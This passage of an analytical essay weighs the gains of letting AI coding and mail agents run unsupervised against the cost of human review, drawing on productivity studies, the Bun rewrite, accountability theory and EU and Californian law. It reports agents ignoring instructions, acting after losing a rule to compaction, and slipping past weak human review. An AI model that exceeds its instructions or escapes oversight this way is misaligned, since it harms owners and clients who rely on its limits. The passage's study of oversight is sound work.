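Together, the tools raised commits by about 180% but releases by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, developers published more new apps, but total use of those apps in their first three months did not grow. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the work, downloads and user reviews also showed no matching rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. Their data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, where much of the value may lie.

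The bottom row of the table comes closest to measuring autonomy, but it has no figure for releases, the final output. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate that effect because agents that work alone cannot publish a release directly. The 30% therefore comes entirely from autocomplete and from agents working alongside a developer.

### Where attention runs short

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. In the standard form of such a model, with every quantity set to 1 before AI arrives, the output of a stage is

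*y* = [*θx*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *θ*)*h*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

Here *x* is what the previous stage supplies, *h* is human effort, *θ* is the weight on the supplied material, and *σ* measures how easily one can replace the other. Their best fit to the autocomplete figures is *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which gives

*y* = (0.75*x*^−3 + 0.25*h*^−3)^(−1/3).

If the supply of code triples but people work no more than before, the stage produces only 53% more. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise its output by at most 59%, and each later stage reduces the gain further.

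This supports premise B, that human attention is a limit. But the same formula makes premise C harder to support, because *y* falls to zero if *h* does. Cutting human effort helps only if that effort contributed little or if an agent can replace it. Human effort in this model also includes deciding what to build and getting it ready for users, so removing approval prompts would relieve only part of the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and it can't show which part of the human effort matters most.

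At the company that He and colleagues studied, review didn't keep up with output. Developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. If the percentages in the first table apply to the total volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number of pull requests with a written human comment also rose, by about two thirds, so reviewers were not doing less.

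The same thing may be happening elsewhere, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October, covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific users account for it. Review rates fell below 30% for a group called "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once. But people had reviewed only about half of that group's pull requests before agents came into use, so agents may have strengthened an existing habit. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds no outside review or comment on 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI.

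### What less supervision adds

Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which is the most direct figure on premise C. Both groups in the comparison at least use the same agent.

However, those users chose auto mode themselves, and Anthropic gives no details of the comparison group. Developers who already ship more, or whose work is easier to leave unattended, have more reason to turn it on. At the company studied by He and colleagues, for example, early adopters of AI tools were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted the tools. Some or all of the 25% could therefore come from differences between developers rather than from auto mode.

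In *Running auto mode in production*, a companion post for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The output figure comes from a different group of users, but together the two figures suggest that interruptions reduce output much less than their number implies. If making interruptions nine times rarer raises output by a quarter at most, developers must have been getting most of the benefit of agents while still approving commands.

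Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a much larger difference in usage records from companies that connect their code to Jellyfish's software. During long stretches of work in which the user was active for at most 30% of the time, agents added about 11,800 lines of code. When the user was active for more than half the time, they added about 1,000.

This is weak evidence that supervision holds agents back. People step in more when work is going badly, and a task that needs a lot of discussion may need little code. Jellyfish Research says it can't separate these explanations. Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, since in the GitHub data they rose far more than any measure of later stages in the process.

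Estimates of the gain from using AI agents include some of the gain from supervising them less. The 46% estimate includes the effect of moving from human to automated review by design, because that move was part of how the company used the tools. It therefore doesn't show how much agents would have added if people had kept reviewing everything as before. Nobody knows how much of the gain came from using agents and how much from reducing human review, because the company didn't keep a comparison group with the old level of review.

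To settle the question, a company could give all its developers the same agent and randomly assign some teams to auto mode. Assigning whole teams would be better than assigning individuals, since one developer's unsupervised work can become another's job to review. The company would then need to measure, over several months, the amount of finished work that people use and any damage the agent causes.

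### Customer service, office work and research

Demirer and colleagues report that studies of generative AI in customer support, law, consulting, writing and coding mostly find productivity gains of 15% to 50%. Most of those studies tested chatbots and autocomplete, whose output a person normally reads before using, so the gains came with close supervision. The studies are good evidence that AI can help someone answer customers, but not that an agent should do it alone.

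The gains also vary by worker and task. In research cited by He and colleagues, AI helped less experienced writers and support staff most, but performance fell on tasks beyond what the models did well. Employers may still need experienced staff to recognise those tasks, and theirs is the time employers would most like to save.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) directly tested what agents produce when they do research on their own. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

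The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. They also ignored instructions, including the length limit for the papers.

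More human attention might have helped, but the reviews the agents already received made little difference. AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the authors later raised, and the agent's own review process never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures.

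Two papers are too few to estimate an acceptance rate, and the authors knew that an agent had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, they judged both papers clear rejections, and Kirgis and colleagues released the materials so that others could check. The study measures only output produced without human supervision, so it can't show how much occasional advice would have added.

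### The cost of waiting

The earlier formula counted the reviewer's time as the only cost of review. If a task loses *w* in value for every hour it waits and approval takes *t* hours, review pays only when

*qdH* > *c* + *wt*.

In the invented example, review cost $20 and prevented $60 of expected harm, so it is still worthwhile if the delay costs less than $40. An eight-hour overnight wait would cost more than that for any task that loses more than $5 per hour of delay.

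How much delay a review causes depends on when it happens. Vorwerck describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. An approval prompt at 10:15 would have held up the work for almost the whole night, whereas reviewing the finished pull requests in the morning would have caused little delay, since they presumably didn't need to be merged at 5 a.m.

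Avoiding delay is a strong reason to let agents work without interruption when the effects of their work can wait for a final check. It justifies skipping that check only if the effect itself is urgent, such as when attackers are already exploiting a security hole and an agent has a fix ready. Even then, the owner needs some reason to think the fix won't make things worse.

### Pressure from competitors

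Companies are already pressing their staff to use AI. He et al. note that Shopify has made effective use of it "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. These policies require staff to use AI, not to stop checking its work, but an output target can lead them to stop checking if they aren't given more time for review. At the company He et al. studied, the number of merged pull requests reflected the increase in speed but not the fall in human review.

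Competition can also make it costly to supervise properly. In the earlier case, a harmful error costs $5,000, of which the firm bears $500 and its client the rest. Dropping the $20 review adds only $6 to the firm's own expected losses, so it can cut its price by up to $14 per task. A rival that keeps the review may then have to follow or lose customers. Once both have dropped it, neither has an advantage, and their clients face $54 more in expected harm per task in return for a price cut of at most $14.

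If clients understood that bargain, they would reject it. Firms could then charge extra for reviewed work, and competition would favour supervision. But clients often can't see how a firm checks its work or trace a loss back to an agent's mistake. When errors do little harm, competition cuts wasteful review, as its defenders claim. A firm that pays $20 to review a task with $2 of expected harm is wasting money, and a rival that stops doing so can reasonably undercut it.

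Competitive pressure helps predict how much autonomy companies will give their agents. It doesn't show that the harm from agents' mistakes is worth accepting, because the pressure is just as strong when other people bear most of that harm.

### Whether the gain exceeds the harm

Extra volume changes the earlier calculation less than it might seem to. Suppose that removing review lets an agent complete 25% more tasks, and keep the other invented figures. At an error rate *q*, the unsupervised agent is worth more when

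1.25 × ($80 − $5,000*q*) > $60 − $2,000*q*,

which means when *q* is below about 0.94%. Without the extra volume, the threshold was 0.67%. At an error rate of 2%, each unsupervised task loses money, so doing more of them only increases the loss, from $20 to $25 for every task the owner would previously have delegated.

This comparison counts the saved $20 and the extra tasks as separate gains. If the developer completes more tasks only by using the time saved on review, some of the gain is counted twice, and the comparison overstates the benefit of autonomy.

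The size of the harm is harder to establish. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, even though people reviewed less. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But people only undo faults they notice, and these figures don't cover security incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain.

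Rework is also hard to separate from progress. The estimated number of bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old faults they had never had time for or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. Outside that company, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) notes an earlier finding that projects adopting an AI code editor briefly gained speed but accumulated more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later worked on AI-assisted code found it no harder to maintain.

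Running costs matter less, at least for that company. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold but was only about $19 by April 2026, excluding other AI tools and people's time. If a pull request takes an engineer even an hour, the model costs less than the engineer's time.

Much of the gain may remain if a person checks only the result, provided that checking takes far less effort than doing the work. An engineer can see whether a change improved a measured score and then read the code. But Kirgis and colleagues found that assessing the research papers properly required an expert in the exact question and days of work. An employer who had to pay for that each time would save little by having an agent write papers that usually failed.

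### When work is cheap to test and easy to undo

The strongest case for autonomy so far is the conversion of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how agents converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Rust rejects many memory errors before a program can run, and such errors had caused crashes in Bun for years.

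At the peak of Bun's rewrite in Rust, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the new version and two others looked for faults without seeing its reasoning. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full conversion took about two days, and the agents then took around 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors that stopped the code from compiling. Nobody approved the individual changes or could have read all of the million or so added lines in the time available.

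Bun's existing test suite made over a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. A version that passed was very likely to behave like the old one, and the tests could run again after every change. Merging the new code did not release it to the public, so there was time to find more faults, though Anthropic started using the new version inside Claude Code in June. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy.

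Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work. The agents were therefore cheaper than hiring the engineers at any salary above $55,000 each, before counting Sumner's own time and the later repairs. The team would also have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features during that year.

But Sumner adds that the team would never have done the work by hand. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warns that estimates of time saved overstate the gain in such cases. If Bun's owners would not have paid for three engineer-years, the conversion was presumably worth less to them than that, though still more than the agents cost. The estimate of three engineer-years is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model.

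The project also had more supervision than one might expect from its speed. Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for the conversion, then tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. About two minutes into the first full run, the agents began using commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work, and he had the instructions changed to forbid this. For most of the 11 days he read their output and corrected the process when it went wrong. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running.

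Even so, the conversion introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, though the same release also fixed 128 older bugs. In one of the new faults, a line of code ran in the test version of Bun but was missing from the version for users, which broke a feature that had seemed to work. Faults like this are tolerable when someone can correct them in the next update, but they would be much harder to accept if each one had sent money to the wrong account.

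Work at Nuro has some of the same advantages. Vorwerck reports that Nuro's overnight agents try to improve measured scores for self-driving software, so each experiment shows whether a change helped. But Zhou returns to approving actions by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and an engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, also approves actions by hand for work on live systems. At Garner Health, a manager who uses auto mode in every session has configured it not to approve emails or other messages. Sending messages is the part of the job that the mailbox owner most wants to hand over.

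## Who answers for what an agent does

A client who receives an email from the mail agent will treat it as coming from the owner. If the email promises a refund that the owner never agreed to, the client needs someone who can explain the promise, honour or withdraw it, and stop it happening again. The agent can write an apology, but somebody else has to answer for what it did, because the agent has no money to pay with and no interests that a penalty could affect.

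In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue that as agents act more independently, the chain between a decision and the person responsible for it becomes longer and harder to trace. Public administration is one of the regulated settings they consider. They also cite research in which people saw decisions fully delegated to AI as less fair than decisions shared between AI and a human, and trusted the responsible official less as a result.

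### Two conditions for meaningful human control

An influential account of how people can remain responsible comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have too little information to control anything. A user who approves every permission prompt without reading it is in much the same position.

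They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so its behaviour would change if those reasons, or the facts bearing on them, changed. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

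Good results don't show that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

### An agent that has lost a rule

Suppose compaction removes the rule "do not delete anything until I confirm" from the mail agent's context. Before compaction, the agent deleted a message only if the owner had confirmed. Afterwards, it may delete messages without confirmation. Tracking has then failed, even if the agent happens to delete only junk and the owner is pleased with the result.

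A harness can restore tracking without restoring the model's memory by holding every deletion until the owner confirms it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole system, however many layers of software separate a person from the final effect. But the harness responds only to the confirmation. If the owner has a reason to keep a thread with a lawyer, the system responds to that reason only if the owner notices the thread in the list of pending deletions before confirming.

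The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, so they could be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the user's. In Chen's experiment, agents that had lost their instructions often broke office policies but mostly still refused to disclose social security numbers, so they were tracking their developers' reasons better than their users'. When an agent handles someone's mailbox, the owner's reasons are surely among those that count.

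Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can satisfy the condition without being perfectly reliable, and say that how reliable it must be depends on its purpose. An owner therefore can't use the condition to decide whether breaking a rule 1% of the time is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm a breach does.

Tracing can fail in the same case. The harness's developer may know that summaries drop rules but expect users to supervise the agent. The owner may know that clients will blame them for lost mail but believe that the agent remembers the rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem with weapons, where some programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and some commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. No single person satisfies both parts of the condition, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

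How often this happens depends on what puts someone "in a position to understand". Codex warns users that compaction can make the model less accurate, but an ordinary owner could read that warning without realising that a standing rule might disappear. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment, was much better placed to understand the risk, so tracing arguably held in her case even though tracking failed.

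Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having decided to drink and drive. Similarly, an owner who is asleep at 3 a.m. can't stop an agent from deleting data, but did choose to turn off its approval prompts at 10 p.m.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should not make this check unreasonably hard. Before the agent continues, a harness could help by showing the owner which standing rules a summary has kept.

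### Answering, preventing and paying

Answering for an outcome means owing other people an explanation and accepting blame where it is deserved. This is different from being able to prevent the outcome, which takes enough knowledge, time and authority, and from bearing the loss. In a small business, all three often fall to the same person, but agents make it easy for them to fall to different people.

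Suppose a company's agent writes 300 replies to clients a day, and a clerk has one hour to approve them, or 12 seconds each. The clerk can't see the clients' histories, and can reject a reply but not pause the agent. The clerk approves a reply that wrongly promises a $5,000 refund.

| | Answers for the reply | Could have prevented it | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Yes, by name in the approval log | Only by luck | Probably not |
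| Company | Yes, to the client | Yes, by allowing more time or keeping replies as drafts | Probably |
| Agent's vendor | Perhaps to the company, but rarely to the client | Perhaps, if the harness had lost a rule | Only if a contract or the law requires it |

Naming the clerk as approver gives the company someone to blame but adds almost no control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

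They also point out that different kinds of legal responsibility require different kinds of control. Some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. So it can be fair to make the company pay for an error nobody there knew about, even though it would be unfair to punish the clerk for it.

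It would be better to give the clerk the means to prevent the error. Safin and Balta note that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it, so the clerk's approval doesn't make a sent email any easier to retrieve. One of their proposals is to have the agent write to a pending record, which a person can amend before it becomes official.

They also distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always stops at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent decides when to stop. An auditor can tell in advance where a checkpoint will occur. Escalation interrupts people less, but it depends on the self-monitoring questioned in premise 3.

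### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on supervision, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's *Article 14* requires providers (roughly, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 14*. A more autonomous agent therefore needs stronger oversight, other things being equal.

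According to a non-binding summary by the European Commission, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and generally to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. The clerk in the example has no power to pause the agent, so probably lacks the necessary authority. This year's amendments kept the requirement that overseers be competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

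None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties of providers and deployers now begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

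Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors of agents often replace the model while keeping the harness, and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change.

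A mail agent that files receipts isn't on the high-risk list. If the same agent screened job applications, it would probably count as a recruitment system, even with the same model and tools.

Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems designed to interact with people have had to tell those people that they are dealing with AI. According to Data Protection Report, this duty covers organisations that run chatbots under their own brand. It is a transparency duty and doesn't require anyone to supervise the conversation.

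The EU's revised product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even without proof of fault. It applies through each member state's national law to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Someone whose agent destroyed their family photographs might have a claim against its vendor if they could show that the agent was defective. A business that lost its client records would have to rely on its contract or on other law. The client who was falsely promised a refund would also need another basis for a claim, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

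### Blaming the machine

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how a client might recover a loss of that kind. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the reduction because its actual policy excluded applications after travel.

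Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

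The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal still held Air Canada liable, because it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. A company whose agent misinforms a client may therefore still be liable even if it published the right answer elsewhere.

The claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, and it succeeded partly because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The case therefore doesn't make companies liable for every false statement by their software. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly might have a better defence.

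Business Law Today also points out that the ruling came from a tribunal, not a court. The chatbot only gave information, and an agent that deletes a client's files or pays the wrong account would raise different legal questions. Even so, it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its software tells people and excuse it when the software's actions harm them.

California has since barred one version of Air Canada's argument. Under section 1714.46 of its *Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The privacy organisation EPIC says the provision has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers the mailbox owner as well as the vendor.

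The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. Much of the difficulty remains, because unpredictability was part of the reason for the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and users can't foresee, and that courts may therefore struggle to apply ordinary liability rules.

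Published research may gradually weaken a company's defence that it could not have foreseen a harm. Several experiments and a widely reported incident have shown agents losing an instruction during a long session, so it is now harder for a company to say it had no idea this might happen. The defence would still be easier to make for a harm that nobody has documented.

### Guidance written for agents

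Most of these rules cover AI systems in general, but Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, first published in January 2026, deals specifically with agents. It recommends that organisations restrict an agent's tools and access before deployment, decide which actions need a person's approval, and monitor the agent once it is in use. It also calls for people to be "meaningfully accountable", which is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want from tracing.

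The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But after an accident, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care could consider what official guidance recommended at the time.

### Whether the rules forbid full autonomy

The AI Act comes closest to directly banning full autonomy in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border control. Once the rule applies, an agent that acted on a match by itself would break it.

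For other high-risk systems, Articles 14 and 26 do not require a person to approve each action. A supervisor who watches the system and can stop it in time may be enough. But the oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it probably could not do that if nobody could intervene before an irreversible harm. If that reading is right, the Act will rule out full autonomy for many high-risk uses from December 2027. No court has yet tested this reading, and a looser one is possible.

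Safin and Balta likewise think that strict rules leave room for autonomy when an agent can do little damage. Their example is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but can't alter any official record. They think the legal and technical barriers are greatest for an agent that carries out a whole procurement process and writes to official records at every step.

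Outside the high-risk categories, the rules described here mostly determine who pays when something goes wrong and leave owners free to run agents unsupervised. Making owners bear more of a loss can still lead them to supervise more. In the earlier example, a firm had a financial reason to skip a $20 review because it bore only $500 of a $5,000 loss.

Liability changes that reason only if clients actually recover their losses. With the same 2% error rate and 60% catch rate, and with *s* as the share of the client's $4,500 that the firm expects to repay, review saves the firm

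0.02 × 0.6 × ($500 + $4,500*s*).

The expected saving exceeds the $20 cost of review only when *s* is above about 26%. If one client in five recovered the full loss and the others got nothing, the expected saving would be $16.80, and the firm would still save money by skipping the review. Many clients may never find out that an agent caused their loss, and few will do as Moffatt did and bring a case over a few hundred dollars.

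Liability also gives clients little protection against losses larger than the firm can pay. If forty correlated errors cost clients $180,000 and the firm has $50,000, the clients will together lose at least $130,000 even if they win every case, unless insurance covers it. Limits on what the agent can do would protect those clients better than a right to sue.

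## How much autonomy is reasonable at present

An owner can set different limits for each of an agent's tasks. A misfiled receipt may take a minute to fix, while a wrong answer could lose the business a client. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on harnesses, treats autonomy as a setting operators can adjust for each task and tool. It also calls full autonomy "rarely appropriate" for deployed agents. That seems right for a whole job, such as running a mailbox, but too strict for some tasks within it.

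### Questions that decide the level

How much autonomy is reasonable depends most on whether someone can undo the effects of an agent's actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, ranks reversibility above its other criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". Arun points out in *The autonomy dial* that reversing an action doesn't necessarily repair the harm. If an agent disables a client's account by mistake, the agent's owner can restore it in seconds, but the client may already have missed a payment deadline.

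The owner should also ask whether someone can easily check the result without relying on the agent's own account. *How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026) contrasts code that automated tests can check with tasks that need human taste, such as renaming part of a program for clarity. In the mailbox, a program can check whether every receipt reached the right folder, but only someone who knows the client can judge whether a reply is tactful.

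How much autonomy is reasonable also depends on who is exposed to a mistake. Owners can accept risks to their own files, but clients and colleagues have usually not agreed to any. According to Mayer Brown (2026), Singapore's framework for agents tells organisations to consider access to sensitive data and how much error the field can tolerate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also considers whether an adversary can influence what the agent reads. A mail agent always has this problem because anyone can send an email.

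The longer an agent runs without review, the more times it can repeat a mistake. Longer sessions also involve more compaction. But if an action has to happen within two minutes and a competent review takes ten, the owner must either let the agent act without approval or not assign it the task.

An agent may lose or ignore a rule that exists only in the conversation, so the owner should grant only the autonomy that would be acceptable if the agent had never seen that rule.

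### Reducing the harm before adding approvals

An owner who dislikes the answers can often change them. Suppose the $80 task from the earlier example is updating a batch of client records, and the harmful error is overwriting records that cost $5,000 to reconstruct. At a 2% error rate, the agent loses $20 per task unsupervised and makes $20 with a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, supervised delegation is worth

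$80 − $20 − 0.02 × 0.864 × $5,000 = −$26.40.

Both arrangements now lose money, so the owner should withhold the task or redesign it. One redesign is to keep backups that the agent can't reach. If that cuts the cost of restoring the records from $5,000 to $500, the value of each arrangement rises considerably.

| Arrangement | Unsupervised | With a $20 review |
|---|---|---|
| No backups, reviewer catches 60% of errors | −$20 | $20 |
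| No backups, reviewer catches 13.6% | −$20 | −$26.40 |
| Backups, reviewer catches 60% | $70 | $56 |

With backups, the review costs $20 and prevents only $6 of expected harm. Even if the reviewer caught every error, the task would be worth $60, compared with $70 without review. Reducing the possible harm can therefore raise the task's value more than adding approvals. In this example, backups without review are better than review without backups if the backups cost less than $50 per task.

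The $500 figure holds only if someone notices the damage while a good backup still exists. If one error in five were noticed too late, the average harm would be $1,400. The unsupervised task would then be worth $52 and the reviewed one $48.80, so skipping the review would still be slightly better. But if the agent leaked the records to a stranger, restoring the originals from a backup would not help the clients.

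Darapaneni and colleagues borrow a limit on protective spending from information security. Under fairly broad assumptions, an organisation should spend no more on protection than about 37% of the loss it would expect without it. For this task, backups reduce that limit from $37 to $3.70, which is another reason to drop the $20 review. The limit is only a rule of thumb here, since a $50 review that prevented the whole $100 of expected loss would be worth buying.

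### Permission levels and a cost formula

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, published in July. An organisation first rates what a system can do, from C1 to C5, and that rating sets the highest level of autonomy the system could have. The organisation then chooses which level to permit, from A1 to A5, based on whether it finds the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign before anyone uses it.

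| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | One limited task each time someone calls it | Carry out the work, with the agent as a tool |
| A2 | Analyse and recommend, but not act | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out a series of steps, if people approve them, can reverse them or have a way to limit the damage | Supervise and interrupt |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, including through irreversible steps | Set the goal and limits, and deal with exceptions |
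| A5 | Make and carry out decisions under a standing policy | Write the policy |

Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A1 to A3. Both their examples operate one level below what the technology would allow. A system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data could run at A4 but runs at A3, because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data that depends on it. A system that answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells could run at A3 but only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

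The data system also shows how hard it can be to tell whether an action is reversible. Zheng and colleagues describe its repairs as reversible, but also warn that a repair job can silently reduce the quality of the data. People can reverse that damage only after they notice it.

Darapaneni and colleagues instead use a formula that weighs the cost of review against expected harm and accounts for errors that spread. Based on it, they recommend a separate level of autonomy for each class of action. They add two constraints: the law may require review regardless of cost, and reviewers can check only so many actions.

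If the client records have no backups, both approaches lead to human review. A current agent could probably plan and finish the whole job, which would allow A4. But a 2% chance of losing $5,000 on an $80 task is hardly acceptable, so the organisation would choose A3 instead and have someone approve the changes. Under the cost formula, reviewing everything is the cheapest policy because the expected harm of $100 exceeds the $20 cost of review.

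A3 allows the agent to update backed-up records without approval, because someone can restore them. Under the cost formula, the cheapest policy is to review nothing if errors don't spread, and about two thirds of the tasks if they spread at the rate used in the earlier example (*β* = 1.5). Reviewing two thirds saves only $1.67 per task over reviewing everything, so the exact share hardly matters. Whether errors spread matters much more, because reviewing nothing costs $10 per task if they don't and $25 if they do.

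Neither approach deals well with a weak reviewer. The cost formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, so without backups, using it would mean reviewing every task even if reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors and each review lost $26.40. Under the permission framework, an organisation could formally satisfy A3 with someone who clicks through the approvals. The organisation would discover that the risk was unacceptable only if it measured how many errors that person caught.

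The cost formula works better than the permission framework for actions that are irreversible but trivial, such as an automatic reply confirming that a message has arrived. The permission framework would require approval, some way to limit the damage, or a grant of A4, even though nobody needs to approve such a reply. The permission framework is safer where an agent could cause a rare but ruinous loss, because an average can make such a loss look small. An owner could sensibly use the framework's levels to set what the agent may do, and the cost formula to decide which checks are worthwhile.

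### Four classes of task

The evidence on memory, judgement, self-monitoring and supervision supports roughly the following levels today.

| Kind of task | Level it supports | Why | Borderline task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated work that a program can test, such as coding on a copy | A4 within the copy, with a person approving what leaves it | Mistakes stay in the copy, and tests find many of them | Analysing a copy of a client database with internet access |
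| Reversible work on shared systems, such as filing mail | A3, usually without approval of each action | Someone can restore the earlier state, but colleagues may rely on a mistake first | Moving meetings in a shared calendar |
| Irreversible acts or acts affecting outsiders, such as replying to clients | A3 with approval of each act, or A2 if the reviewer can't judge it | Nobody can fully repair the harm, and outsiders did not choose the risk | Emailing incoming documents to the right department |
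| Open-ended standing authority over money, people or infrastructure | A2 | The possible loss has no clear limit, and no realistic record could rule out rare disasters | Reordering office supplies |

Having the agent analyse a copy of the client database protects the original records but not the clients' privacy. The analysis counts as isolated work if the agent has no internet access. An agent with access could publish the data, so the owner should treat its analysis as work that affects outsiders.

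An agent that reschedules a meeting can easily restore the original time, but by then someone may have missed the meeting. It can safely reverse a change to an internal meeting that is three weeks away, but it needs approval to move a client meeting scheduled for tomorrow.

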